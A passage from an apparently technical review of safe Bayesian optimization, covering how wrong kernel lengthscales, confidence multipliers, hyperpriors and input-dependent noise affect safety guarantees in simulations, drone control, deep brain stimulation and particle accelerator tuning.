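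With B = 2.5 and this noise level, Abbasi-Yadkori's formula adds about 3.7 to B after the first measurement, so the multiplier β was already about 6.2. That is more than three times the usual β = 2, but it was still too small for some functions. It did remove over three-quarters of the unsafe runs without reducing final performance, so β = 2 was a poor choice even for a user willing to accept some risk.

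The settings that removed the remaining violations also kept many runs from starting. With the correct norm, nearly a third of the runs never left their starting point, and with twice the correct norm, more than two-thirds didn't. Such runs are trivially safe, so the zeros in the last two Real-β columns partly reflect inactivity.

The performance figures probably understate how much is lost when a run never starts. If the figures include those runs, they must have averaged at least 66% when B = 20, even if every other run reached 100%. Their starting inputs would then have been fairly good. An engineer who starts from a poor controller, as the drone team did, would lose more by getting stuck.

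LoSBO did best in both respects, but it was given the slope of each function to within about 10%. The comparison therefore shows that a good Lipschitz constant is more useful than a correct norm bound, but it doesn't show that users can find such a constant.

### A wrong lengthscale and a wrong smoothness

Another set of simulations used Matérn kernels with ν = 3/2. When the model's lengthscale was four times too long, the algorithm made unsafe trials even though B was the function's true norm under the original lengthscale. As calculated earlier, this lengthscale error can multiply the norm by up to 8, so a norm of 10 could grow to 80.

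How often this happened is unclear, because the published version of the paper, from September 2024, still contains two figures that cannot both be correct as worded. It reports safety violations in 12.57% of all runs, but also reports that the worst function had violations in 943 of its 10,000 runs, or 9.43%. An average over all functions cannot exceed the value for the worst one. A misplaced decimal point would explain the conflict, since an average of 1.257% would be consistent with a maximum of 9.43%, but nothing in the paper confirms this. The 9.43% figure alone shows that the 1% guarantee failed.

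More than 10% of individual trials were unsafe in Zhang, Park and Simeone's SE simulation, where the wrong lengthscale made the norm infinite. The Lipschitz rule probably kept Fiedler and colleagues' counts lower by limiting how far the algorithm extrapolates. The version used on the drone has no such limit, so these counts may understate its exposure to a wrong lengthscale.

With a lengthscale one fifth of the correct one, both Real-β-SafeOpt and LoSBO found worse inputs than with the lengthscale that was too long. As expected, the cautious error of making the lengthscale too short mainly reduces performance, since it raises the norm of a function of one input by a factor of at most √5, or about 2.2.

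Fiedler and colleagues generated functions from the Matérn kernel and modelled them with an SE kernel of the same lengthscale, which assumes the wrong smoothness. The performance curves looked essentially the same as with the correct kernel. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the lengthscale matters more than the type of kernel in this setting.

This seems right for short runs, but the test was mild. Each function was a weighted sum of Matérn bumps, which have continuous slope and curvature and jump only in the third derivative. The RKHS of the same kernel also contains functions with sudden breaks in curvature, which are harder for an SE model. According to the theorems on smoothness, the mismatch also does more harm as data accumulate, so 20 measurements gave little chance to see its effect. A score that drops suddenly when a controller becomes unstable would be a much harder test.

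### A brain stimulation simulation with a more reassuring result

Deep brain stimulation treats symptoms such as tremor with electrical pulses from implanted electrodes. Clinicians choose settings for each patient, and some settings cause side effects. *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression* describes a system that measures tremor with a smartwatch and changes the settings automatically.

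Cooper and Netoff (2022), in *Multidimensional Bayesian Estimation for Deep Brain Stimulation Using the SafeOpt Algorithm*, tested SafeOpt on a simulated cost function designed to be biologically plausible, with noise based on experimental data. SafeOpt converged as quickly as ordinary Bayesian optimization and was much better at avoiding high-cost settings. With three adjustable parameters, it needed about 30 iterations. They found SafeOpt relatively robust to wrong hyperparameters, and considerably more robust when it fitted them during the run.

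The two studies had different designs, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the counts above and the earlier warnings about fitting. To look for failures, Fiedler and colleagues generated many functions with a large norm, repeated each run 10,000 times and counted a run as unsafe after a single bad trial. They also reported the worst function separately. Cooper and Netoff built a plausible response and compared SafeOpt with ordinary Bayesian optimization, which does not try to avoid bad settings. An algorithm can do much better than ordinary Bayesian optimization and still make an occasional unsafe trial.

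Rare failures are also easy to miss. Suppose an experimenter makes 20 runs with β = 2, each on a new function of the kind that Fiedler and colleagues generated. With an average failure rate of 3.95%, there is a 45% chance that all 20 runs will be safe and the experimenter will conclude that the algorithm is robust.

The benefit of fitting depends on how the initial lengthscale is wrong. Fitting can speed up the search by lengthening a lengthscale that is too short, and it can shorten one that is too long once the measurements reveal the curvature. They would do so if the response changed noticeably within the safe region. In the dangerous case described earlier, a plateau with a cliff beyond it, the safe measurements favour a lengthscale that is too long. Good results on a plausible cost function therefore support fitting for functions of that kind, but are little evidence about functions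 with cliffs.

Cooper and Netoff also found that SafeOpt did worse when the stimulator offered only coarse steps between settings, which fits the theory well. SafeOpt probably did worse because the next available setting was often too far away for a conservative model to certify as safe.

Noise in clinical measurements may be a more serious problem than it was in these simulations. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025), in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, used published effects of neurological and psychiatric treatments to simulate patients with different noise levels. Standard Bayesian optimization did not consistently identify the best settings when the treatment changed the outcome by less than 0.3 standard deviations (Cohen's d below 0.3). An experimenter would need about 89 measurements at each of two settings for a difference of 0.3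 standard deviations to be twice its standard error.

Dastin-van Rijn and Widge attribute most of these failures to sampling too often at the boundaries. A GP is usually least certain there, and when the measurements contain little information, that uncertainty can largely determine the next input. If one boundary is the strongest permitted stimulation, the search may keep returning to the settings most likely to cause side effects. Their tests used standard Bayesian optimization, which has no safe set, so the results do not give a failure rate for SafeOpt, but they do show that a simulation with too little noise can make an algorithm look better than it would be in patients.

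### Thirty clean flights and one crash

The 30 safe drone flights with a linear controller, described at the beginning, also used β = 2. In the simulations, this multiplier led to unsafe runs for at least 14 functions, so why did it work on the drone?

One likely reason is that the drone model's lengthscale was too short, which can compensate for a multiplier that is too small. The lengthscale was 0.05, a fourteenth of the range of each gain. Berkenkamp and colleagues expected the drone's score to be roughly quadratic in the gains, which would make it vary much more slowly than the model assumed. The simulated functions had a lengthscale of a seventh of their domain, and the model used exactly that value, so the lengthscale provided no safety margin.

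The signal variance is harder to explain. Berkenkamp and colleagues report signal and noise standard deviations of 5% and 10% of the initial controller's performance. Taken literally, this puts the first score 20 prior standard deviations from the prior mean, although they say they chose the signal variance to leave room for larger scores. Perhaps the percentages refer to a different baseline. If they are correct as printed, the run succeeded with a signal variance that was far too small, which would make it a good example of a safe run on invalid bounds.

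The team stopped a later experiment with a nonlinear controller after a serious crash. The controller had two adjustable parameters, a time constant, which sets how quickly the drone reacts, and a damping ratio. The score was based on how closely the drone followed a one-metre change in position. With this score as the only safety criterion, the algorithm started from a time constant of 0.9 and certified values as low as 0.3. Such low values make the controller react so aggressively that it amplifies measurement noise.

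The kernel settings were cautious by the team's own standards. The lengthscale was again 0.05, so the certified region extended 12 lengthscales from the starting point. Short lengthscales kept each step short, but the data contained no sign of the danger ahead, because faster reactions improve the score until the drone becomes unstable. Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that the score then drops abruptly, which violates the GP model's assumptions. No norm bound for an SE or Matérn kernel covers such a jump.

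They solved the problem by measuring angular velocity, because high values are a sign that a drone is oscillating. They added a limit of 0.5 radians per second, with its own GP that had a lengthscale of 0.2, a signal standard deviation of 0.25 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The manoeuvre itself requires about 0.4 radians per second, so the margin to the limit was usually below 0.1.

With this second constraint, the algorithm stopped before reaching the dangerous time constants and improved the controller by raising the damping ratio. Angular velocity rises before a crash, whereas the tracking score collapses only when the crash happens. The same two-part approach later kept the drone safe while it flew in a circle at up to 1.8 metres per second. Choosing a safety measurement that changes gradually improved safety more here than a cautious lengthscale did.

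### Tuning two particle accelerators

The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland has used safe Bayesian optimization on two accelerators, where beam losses can damage equipment. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) reports tuning the X-ray pulse energy of the Swiss Free Electron Laser with up to 40 parameters while satisfying the safety constraints. In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (2022), Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues also report experiments on the 1.3-megawatt High-Intensity Proton Accelerator. They tuned up to 16 parameters subject to 224 constraints and describe the results on both machines as promising.

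A grid over 16 parameters would be far too large for SafeOpt, so their algorithm alternates between two smaller searches. It first takes measurements in a small ball around the best setting found so far, then searches along a line in the direction that looks most promising. In the main version, each new setting can differ from the current best by at most a tenth of the parameter range. They introduced this limit partly because the accelerator's feedback systems may not be able to follow large changes.

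The step limit also provides some protection against a wrong kernel. If the lengthscale is too long, the GP may certify distant settings as safe, but the algorithm cannot move to them in one step. It can still reach an unsafe setting near the current best one, or a more distant one over several steps.

During a run, the software plots the measurements, the confidence bounds and the predicted safe range along the current line, and an expert can adjust the kernel's lengthscale if the plot looks wrong. Kirschner and colleagues demonstrate this on an artificial function with lengthscales of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The shorter lengthscales expand the safe range in smaller steps. With 0.5, the model predicts the safe range incorrectly after the first measurement, and the algorithm then queries an unsafe input.

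An operator who knows the machine might see that the predicted range is implausibly wide. This helps because people who have spent years tuning an accelerator probably know more about its safe settings than about lengthscales. However, the first measurement in this example does not contradict the wrong model, so someone without that experience would see narrow bounds and no reason to intervene. Like automatic fitting, adjusting the lengthscale in response to noisy data also invalidates the norm-based proof.

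Fiedler and colleagues include the 2019 accelerator work among the implementations that set confidence bounds by a rule of thumb. They found fixed multipliers of β = 2, 3 and 4 in other papers. The right value depends on the number of constraints, because a setting is safe only if it satisfies all of them. If each of 224 constraints independently had a 1% chance of failing during a run, all of them would hold in only 11% of runs. Even for a single decision with a correct Gaussian model, keeping the total risk at 1% would require a multiplier of about 3.9, compared with 2.3 for one constraint. Beam losses at neighbouring monitors are likely to rise together, which would reduce the combined risk by an unknown amount.

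Noise can cause violations even when the bounds are correct. The GP predicts the average loss at a setting, but the proton accelerator's safety system reacts when an individual loss monitor exceeds its limit. If the noise is Gaussian and the average loss is two noise standard deviations below the limit, a single reading exceeds the limit 2.3% of the time, but at least one of 30 readings does so half the time. Kirschner and colleagues therefore allow for an extra safety margin below the limit. With an average loss four standard deviations below the limit, the chance that at least one of 30 readings exceeds it would be about 0.1%.

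### What zero failures can show

Suppose each trial has the same probability p of being unsafe, independently of the others. The probability of n safe trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the 30 drone flights, this limit is 9.5%, so the results are compatible with an algorithm that is unsafe in about one of every ten or eleven trials. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of trials, gives 10%.

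Even this limit is too optimistic, because the flights were neither independent nor equally risky. All the flights used the same lengthscale and multiplier, so if the bounds were valid for one flight, they were more likely to be valid for the next. Many flights also tested gains close to ones already known to work. If only ten of the 30 flights tried gains far from those, the limit for such a flight would be 26%.

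SafeOpt's guarantee concerns whole runs rather than single trials, which weakens the evidence further. The table applies the same formula to whole runs.

| Runs, all of them safe | Highest failure rate per run compatible with this result at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The 30 flights with the linear controller make up one run. To support a guarantee with δ = 0.01 by counting violations alone, the team would have needed 299 safe runs, or 8,970 flights. Even for the worst function in the simulations, a single run with β = 2 is safe 71% of the time, so one safe run is weak evidence that a model is good.

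Combining results from different machines does not help much. Tokmak's pendulum also completed 30 iterations safely, and 60 safe trials would reduce the upper limit on the violation probability per trial to about 5%. But the two experiments used different algorithms and unrelated score functions. The combined limit would describe an average over machines that happened to appear in papers, and an engineer needs the limit for one particular machine.

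The same caution applies to simulations. With the correct norm, Fiedler and colleagues observed no unsafe trials in a million runs, but those runs involved only 100 functions. The 10,000 safe runs on each function limit its failure rate to 0.03%. For functions in general, the sample size is 100, so up to 3% of functions generated in the same way could still cause problems. The theorem covers the untested functions here, since it applies to every function whose norm is at most B. Without it, more runs on the same 100 functions would not lower the 3% limit.

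A count of zero violations is less certain on real equipment than in a simulation. The drone team had only noisy scores, so a setting slightly below the threshold could have produced a score above it. A trial would provide more evidence if it also reported how close each score came to the threshold. Thirty scores far above it would suggest a comfortable margin, but several just above it would suggest that luck played a part.

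### Failures that go unreported

Published trials probably understate how often violations occur, because a safe run is easier to publish than a crash. Suppose ten laboratories each make one run with a 20% chance of a violation, and only those with a safe run publish. On average, eight papers would appear, showing no violations in eight runs, although the true rate is one in five. If all ten laboratories published, there would be only an 11% chance of a record with no violations.

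Reported violation counts can also omit failures from preliminary tests. A team may crash a robot in these tests, shorten the lengthscale or raise β, and then report only the final run. These changes are sensible engineering, but if the team claims that the method is safe from the first trial, it should count the crash. Fiedler and colleagues argue that SafeOpt with a β found by trial and error is in effect a different algorithm. They conclude that, in practice, SafeOpt and its relatives produce cautious behaviour rather than strict safety.

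Berkenkamp and colleagues reported their drone's crash, and their explanation of it is among the most useful parts of the paper. But they conclude that the algorithm optimized the parameters without violating the safety constraints, which is true of the experiments with suitable constraints. A survey based on abstracts and conclusions would therefore record no failures for this drone.

Accelerators may be a better source of failure rates than robots. The proton accelerator has a safety system that stops the beam when losses exceed a limit, so most failures waste time but don't damage equipment, and operators could log every stop. The team could estimate a failure rate per run for at least one real machine from several hundred short tuning runs, including aborted ones, if it fixed the kernel, the lengthscale and β before the first run. Those runs would still take a great deal of beam time.

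## Averaging over hyperparameters compared with bounding over them

In most of the runs counted so far, the algorithm treated one lengthscale as known. A user who is unsure of the lengthscale can instead put a prior on it, called a hyperprior, and let the data update it. A fully Bayesian GP averages the predictions over all lengthscales, giving more weight to the more probable ones. A robust bound has to hold for every lengthscale in a range that probably contains the true one. These approaches can lead to opposite decisions about the same input.

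### How the averaging works

Write θ for the hyperparameters. Their posterior density is proportional to the marginal likelihood times the hyperprior. It rarely has a usable formula, so the usual approach is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each value of θ in proportion to its posterior probability. Each of the M sampled values θⱼ gives an ordinary GP with mean μⱼ(x) and standard deviation σⱼ(x). The averaged prediction is a mixture of these M Gaussians, with

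mean: m(x) = (1/M) Σ μⱼ(x)

variance: (1/M) Σ σⱼ²(x) + (1/M) Σ (μⱼ(x) − m(x))²

The variance averaged over hyperparameters has two parts, the average uncertainty within each model and the spread of the models' means. Both parts depend on the measured scores, whereas the standard deviation with fixed hyperparameters does not.

The mixture is not Gaussian, so the range within two standard deviations of the mean may not contain 95% of its probability. Lalchand and Rasmussen (2019), in *Approximate Inference for Fully Bayesian Gaussian Process Regression*, therefore sample from the mixture at each input and use the samples' 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

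### Better predictions and better searches

Lalchand and Rasmussen compared averaging over hyperparameters with maximum likelihood on four datasets. On a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, they trained on the first 545 of 732 values and predicted the rest. Averaging reduced the root-mean-square error from 4.23 to 2.37. The error also fell from 21.1 to 16.5 on airline data and from 6.1 to 5.5 on concrete data, but did not change on nearly linear wine data. The carbon dioxide test is the most relevant to safe exploration because it required long extrapolation. In that test, the averaged intervals contained the true values, while maximum likelihood understated the uncertainty. But the model had hundreds of measurements, far more than a safe exploration run has when it certifies its first new input.

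In *How Bayesian Should Bayesian Optimisation Be?*, De Ath, Everson and Fieldsend (2021) compared averaging over hyperparameters with using a single estimate that maximized the posterior density. They ran ordinary Bayesian optimization on 15 test functions with two to ten inputs, at four noise levels, with 51 runs per setting. Averaging helped expected improvement when each input had its own lengthscale, especially without noise, but had no consistent advantage when all inputs shared one. For algorithms that try the input with the best confidence bound, averaging almost always made the search worse, which they attribute to excessive exploration.

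That last result shows why a ranking by search performance is a poor guide to safety. The extra uncertainty that makes an ordinary search explore too widely would make SafeOpt certify fewer inputs as safe. All the runs also began with measurements spread over the whole domain, and no input was dangerous.

### A certified input with a 23% risk

In the earlier example with one measurement, the algorithm certified the candidate x = 1 when it assumed a lengthscale of 4 but not when it assumed a lengthscale of 1. Suppose the posterior gives these lengthscales weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The mixture's mean at the candidate is 0.92. The within-model variance is 0.126 and the between-model variance is 0.012, so the mixture's standard deviation is 0.37. With β = 2, the lower bound is 0.18, which is above the threshold of 0, so the algorithm certifies the candidate. The percentile method gives a lower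 limit of 0.06, which is also above the threshold.

Under the mixture, the probability that the candidate is unsafe is 2.3%. Almost all of this comes from the shorter lengthscale, under which the risk is 23%. Averaging multiplies that risk by 0.1, the user's prior weight on the shorter lengthscale, which the single measurement leaves unchanged because it does not favour either lengthscale. The algorithm would certify the candidate for any weight on the shorter lengthscale up to about 0.19.

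2.3% is still the right number for some decisions. If a manufacturer runs this trial on 1,000 machines and a tenth of them have the shorter lengthscale, about 23 of the trials will be unsafe. An engineer with one machine should also use 2.3% to weigh the benefit of the trial against the harm a failure would do, if the engineer's weights express everything known about the machine.

The average is the wrong quantity if the risk must be low for every lengthscale that remains plausible. It can also mislead over a whole run, because a machine has the same lengthscale throughout. Suppose the algorithm makes ten independent decisions like this one and learns nothing about the lengthscale in between. The chance of at least one unsafe trial is 0.1% with the longer lengthscale and 92% with the shorter one. The average doesn't show that one machine in ten is very likely to have an unsafe trial.

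### Bounding over a range of lengthscales

Capone and colleagues use the posterior to find a range of lengthscales, from ℓ′ to ℓ″, that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. If there are several inputs, each has its own range. Many ranges qualify, and they aim for the smallest one around the fitted lengthscale ℓ₀. Let β be a multiplier that would be large enough for any lengthscale in the range if that lengthscale were known to be correct, except with probability ρ. Their bound is

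|f(x) − μ(x; ℓ₀)| ≤ γ (β + 2‖y‖/√λ) σ(x; ℓ′)

Here ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared measurements, √λ is the noise standard deviation, and γ² is the product of the ratios ℓ″/ℓ′ over all inputs. The bound holds at every x with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − ρ).

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true lengthscale ℓ lies in the range. In that case, f(x) is within βσ(x; ℓ) of the mean μ(x; ℓ) everywhere, except with probability ρ.
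2. The standard deviation σ(x; ℓ) is at most γσ(x; ℓ′). This is the scaling result described earlier for wrong lengthscales. It holds because γ² times the kernel with lengthscale ℓ′, minus the kernel with lengthscale ℓ, is itself a valid kernel. A random function from the scaled kernel is therefore a random function from the kernel with lengthscale ℓ plus an independent one, and adding an independent function cannot reduce the uncertainty.
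3. The user works with the mean at ℓ₀, not at the unknown ℓ. Bull's lemma limits the norms of both means at lengthscale ℓ′, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a limit on their difference, which gives the term with ‖y‖.

The printed proof of step 3 assumes that the squared norm of a difference is at most the sum of the squared norms, which is not always true. A more careful calculation confirms the result and even allows √2 in place of the 2.

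This guarantee is Bayesian. It assumes that the lengthscale is drawn from the hyperprior and f from the corresponding GP. It also holds for only one dataset, so a user who wants it to hold throughout a run of 30 trials would have to divide δ and ρ by about 30.

For the single measurement above, the range from 1 to 4 gives γ = 2, and ‖y‖/√λ is 10. With β = 2, the multiplier is 2 × (2 + 20) = 44, and the bound extends 35 units on either side of the mean. The model's standard deviation was only 1 before it had any data, so the bound is useless. The problem gets worse with more inputs. If the range spans a factor of two for each of 21 inputs, γ alone is about 1,450.

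The theorem's general inequalities cause most of this excess. Capone and colleagues note that the user can calculate how much the means differ and use that instead of the ‖y‖ term. In the example, the means at x = 1 differ by at most 0.36 and the largest standard deviation is 0.80, at the shortest lengthscale, so a half-width of 0.36 + 2 × 0.80 is enough. This gives a lower bound of −0.99, the same as for a lengthscale of 1 alone, and the algorithm rejects the candidate that averaging certified.

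This protection covers only lengthscales inside the range. If the weight on the shorter lengthscale were 0.04 instead of 0.1, a 95% range could leave it out, and the robust bound would then certify the input too.

### What the experiments tested

Because the theorem's multiplier is so large, Capone and colleagues tested a simpler interval. They set γ to 1, dropped the ‖y‖ term and set their scaling factor to 2. The square root of this factor multiplies the standard deviation, so the interval was the fitted mean plus or minus 1.41 standard deviations, using the standard deviation at the shortest lengthscale in the range. They also allowed for uncertainty in the signal and noise variances. The table shows how often test values fell outside this interval and outside intervals with the same multiplier from a fitted GP and a fully Bayesian GP.

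| Data and number of training points | Fitted GP | Fully Bayesian GP | Robust version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, 50 | 41% | 36% | 19% |
| Boston house prices, 450 | 48% | 44% | 35% |
| Mauna Loa carbon dioxide, 50 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Wine quality, 200 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 850 | 98% | 76% | 8% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 10,000 | 97% | not run | 1% |

A Gaussian variable lies more than 1.41 standard deviations from its mean 16% of the time, so even a perfect model would not score zero. The scoring formula also compares noisy test values with the standard deviation of the noise-free function. If the noise had the same standard deviation, a correct model would score 32%. This mismatch may explain why all three methods did worse on the Boston data with more training points, since more data reduce the uncertainty about the function but not the noise in the test values.

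The noise affects all three methods, and it is unlikely to explain the 98% violation rate on the Sarcos data. If the errors were Gaussian, that rate would mean they were typically more than 50 times as large as the fitted GP's standard deviation. Averaging helped only a little there, while using the shortest plausible lengthscale helped a great deal. However, wider intervals always have fewer violations, and the table doesn't include widths, so it doesn't show how much the extra protection would reduce exploration. The training and test points were also randomly selected from the same data, whereas in a safe run the GP has to predict beyond its measurements.

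Capone and colleagues also simulated a robot arm with one joint, using models trained on only 10 data points. The controller's gains, which set how forcefully it corrected errors, rose with the model's uncertainty. In 100 simulations from random starting positions, the robust version achieved the desired tracking error of at most 1, while the fitted and fully Bayesian versions did not. High gains can themselves be dangerous on a real machine, as the drone's crash showed.

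These experiments support the shortest plausible lengthscale as a practical rule. They do not test the theorem, whose multiplier would have been far larger.

### How much the hyperprior decides

Averaging and bounding start from the same hyperparameter posterior, and with few measurements the hyperprior largely determines it. For the Boston data, Capone and colleagues used a uniform hyperprior on lengthscales from 0.1 to 100. This hyperprior is not neutral, because it puts 99% of its weight on lengthscales above 1.

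The effect appears in the earlier example, where two noisy measurements of a cosine left the likelihood almost flat at long lengthscales. With this uniform hyperprior, the shortest range containing 95% of the posterior runs from 6.6 to 100. Using the simplified robust interval with β = 2, the algorithm then certifies inputs up to about 3.7, far beyond the point where the cosine becomes negative. A hyperprior uniform on the logarithm of the lengthscale, with the same limits, gives a range from 0.1 to about 79, and the algorithm certifies nothing beyond 0.35. The data are the same in both cases, and neither hyperprior is based on any knowledge of the function.

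A user should therefore choose the short-lengthscale end of the hyperprior from outside evidence, for example tests on similar machines. Fitting the hyperprior to the same data as the model weakens the protection. For the two largest Sarcos datasets, Capone and colleagues centred the hyperprior on the fitted hyperparameters and used the data to set its width, partly because the range would otherwise have been too conservative. Lalchand and Rasmussen also centred their hyperprior on the fitted values for the airline data, which were too sparse to determine several hyperparameters.

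Sampling errors also matter most for short lengthscales. De Ath and colleagues kept 256 samples for each decision, so only about six would lie in the lowest 2.5% of the lengthscales. A chain can also miss a separate peak in the posterior. In the example with two lengthscales, a chain that never visited the shorter one would give a lower bound of 0.43, with no sign that it had missed a peak. Lalchand and Rasmussen ran four chains to detect jumps between peaks.

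Every step of the chain requires inverting an n × n matrix, which takes time proportional to n³. With De Ath and colleagues' settings, each decision takes at least 15,000 steps. This is manageable for 30 measurements, because the matrices are tiny and each trial on a real machine is expensive. Prediction time matters more for a controller that has to react within milliseconds, because averaging requires one GP per sample for each prediction, while the robust interval requires only two GPs once the range is known. Approximating the posterior by a Gaussian is usually faster than sampling, but it gave worse searches than MCMC in De Ath and colleagues' tests. They suggest that the real posterior was too curved for a Gaussian to fit.

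### Adding a simulator to the model

A simulator can supply data from outside the safe set, where the real machine cannot go. *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler, 2023) extends the bound of Capone and colleagues to a multi-task GP, which models the real machine and its simulators together. The correlations between these tasks are additional hyperparameters. If the signal variance is 1 and there are no real measurements near some input, an exact simulator result there leaves a standard deviation of 0.44 for the real machine at a correlation of 0.9, and 0.87 at a correlation of 0.5. Overestimating the correlation can therefore make the interval too narrow, as a lengthscale that is too long can, and in this example it halves the width.

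Lübsen and colleagues put a hyperprior on the correlation matrix and find a set of matrices that contains most of the posterior probability. If the model uses a matrix C′ and the true one is C, the standard deviation under C is at most γ times the one under C′, where γ² is the largest eigenvalue of C′⁻¹C. With one simulator, assuming a correlation of 0.5 when the true value is 0.9 requires γ = 1.13. Assuming 0.9 when the true value is 0.5 requires γ = 2.24, and γ grows without limit as the assumed correlation approaches 1, so a low assumed correlation is the cautious choice.

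The method was tested on a simulation of the laser synchronization system at the European XFEL, an X-ray laser facility. One model stood in for the real system, and two altered versions served as its simulators. In each step, the algorithm evaluated the stand-in once and the simulators 15 times. It found better controller settings than a method similar to SafeOpt, with fewer evaluations of the stand-in. However, sampling doubled the computing time per step compared with ordinary multi-task optimization.

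This comparison measured speed rather than safety. Lübsen and colleagues dropped the term for the difference between the means because it made the bounds too conservative, and they set β to 2 before scaling by γ. They also adjusted the other hyperparameters until optimization without simulators was safe. The results therefore do not show whether the full bound would protect a machine whose correlation with its simulator is uncertain.

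That correlation is hard to estimate from a few measurements. Hvarfner, Daulton and colleagues (2026) found this for ordinary optimization in *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*. They gave a multi-task GP five measurements of a target function and four of each of two related functions, both of which had a true correlation of 0.8 with the target. In one typical run, maximum likelihood estimated the correlations as +1.00 and −0.95. Across 25 runs, the estimates often had the wrong sign or were at the extremes. Using the whole posterior, as Lübsen and colleagues do, should at least reveal this uncertainty, but the result then depends heavily on the hyperprior. Their hyperpriors come from a standard family with an adjustable shape parameter. With one simulator and only positive correlations allowed, changing this parameter from 2 to 0.5 raises the prior probability of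 a correlation above 0.9 from 1.5% to 29%.

Hvarfner and colleagues recommend ruling out negative correlations, estimating each task's mean and scale within the model, and measuring some of the same inputs in every task. In a safe run, those shared inputs must lie in the safe set. Measurements there can show that the simulator matches the machine within that set, but the model applies the same correlation everywhere, even where the simulator doesn't reproduce a sharp drop in the real score.

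## Noise that varies across the input space

Most of the models so far assume the same noise variance at every input. Kirschner and Krause (2018), in *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise*, point out that the noise on physical systems often varies greatly with the settings. A drone with gains well within the stable range may score almost the same on every flight, while gains close to instability can turn small disturbances into large differences in score. The noise is then highest near the edge of the safe set, where SafeOpt's decisions are riskiest.

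### What a single noise variance does to the bounds

A larger noise variance λ reduces the influence of each reading on both the mean and the standard deviation. The noise limit R in the multiplier β must be high enough for the noisiest input the algorithm tries.

Suppose the algorithm takes four readings at one input, and the prior has almost no influence there. The user assumes a noise standard deviation of 0.1, but at this input it is actually 0.5. The model computes a standard error of 0.05 for the average of the readings, when the true standard error is 0.25. Its two-standard-error interval extends 0.1 on either side of the average, which is only 0.4 true standard errors, so it contains the true function value about 31% of the time instead of 95%. The lower bound is above the true function value about 34% of the time.

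More repeats don't improve the coverage, which would still be 31% after 100 readings, because the assumed and true standard errors shrink at the same rate. But the problem is detectable from the scatter of the four readings. If the noise is Gaussian, an interval of 3.18 standard errors, calculated from the four readings' own standard deviation, has 95% coverage at any noise level.

If the user assumes a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and the true value is 0.1, the interval is five times wider than necessary. Narrowing it to the proper width takes 25 times as many readings.

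Fitting one constant to all the data gives a value between the two noise levels. If nine readings in ten come from a quiet region with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and the rest from a region with 0.5, the average variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.18. The interval in the noisy region then has 54% coverage. A safe run that starts in a quiet region collects this kind of data.

Using a single noise constant also makes the mean less accurate. Suppose the function has nearly the same value at two nearby inputs, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 at one and 0.5 at the other. Weighting the two readings equally gives an error with a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 0.1 from using the less noisy reading alone. Weighting each reading by the inverse of its noise variance reduces it to 0.098.

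### Telling noise from a rapidly varying function

As described earlier, a fit can mistake noise for rapid variation in the function, or the reverse. With signal variance κ², correlation r between the two function values, and ρ(x) for the noise standard deviation at x, the expected squared difference is

E(y₁ − y₂)² = 2κ²(1 − r) + ρ²(x₁) + ρ²(x₂)

Suppose readings taken at inputs 0.2 apart typically differ by 0.2. An SE kernel with a signal variance of 1 can explain this with a lengthscale of 1 and no noise, or with an infinite lengthscale and a noise standard deviation of 0.14.

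Noise that varies across the input space makes it harder to tell noise from real variation. If the fitted constant matches the noise in the quiet region, the model can fit the scatter elsewhere only with a short lengthscale, which slows the search. If the constant rises to cover the scatter, the model may treat real variation in the quiet region as noise and use too long a lengthscale, which is the dangerous error. A reading 0.5 below its neighbours is five standard deviations away if the noise standard deviation is 0.1, but only one if it is 0.5, so the model may smooth over the start of a real drop.

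Repeated readings at one input separate the two explanations, because only the noise can differ between them. A few repeats give only a rough estimate of the noise. With four Gaussian readings, the 95% confidence interval for the noise standard deviation runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the sample standard deviation, and with ten it runs from 0.69 to 1.8 times.

### Safe on average or safe every time

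As in the proton accelerator example, SafeOpt's guarantee concerns the average result f(x), not individual outcomes. Whether that is enough depends on where the noise comes from. If a sensor is imprecise, a bad reading harms nobody, and only f(x) matters. If the machine itself behaves differently from trial to trial, each outcome has to be safe. The two requirements are

safe mean: μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h

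safe outcomes: μ(x) − βσ(x) − zρ(x) ≥ h

where h is the safety threshold and z depends on how many outcomes have to be safe. For a 99% chance that 30 Gaussian outcomes all stay above the threshold, z is 3.4. The table shows how far above the threshold the average of the repeats has to be, using β = 2 and the correct noise level.

| Noise standard deviation | Repeats | Margin for a safe mean | Margin for 30 safe outcomes |
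|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.50 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.80 |

Repeating a measurement reduces the model's uncertainty about the mean, σ(x), but not the noise, ρ(x), so more data cannot make a noisy setting safe on every trial if its mean is too close to the safety threshold. LoSBO's doubled noise limit addresses the same problem for bounded noise.

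To bound the mean, the user needs to know the noise only at inputs already tried, but to bound outcomes, the user must also know ρ(x) at the candidate before the first trial there.

### Learning the noise level with a second GP

In *Regression with Input-dependent Noise*, Goldberg, Williams and Bishop (1998) model the logarithm of the noise variance with a GP of its own, which keeps the variance positive. With Σ for the diagonal matrix of noise variances at the measured inputs, the prediction of a new outcome at x has

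mean: k(x)ᵀ(K + Σ)⁻¹y

variance: k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + Σ)⁻¹k(x) + ρ²(x)

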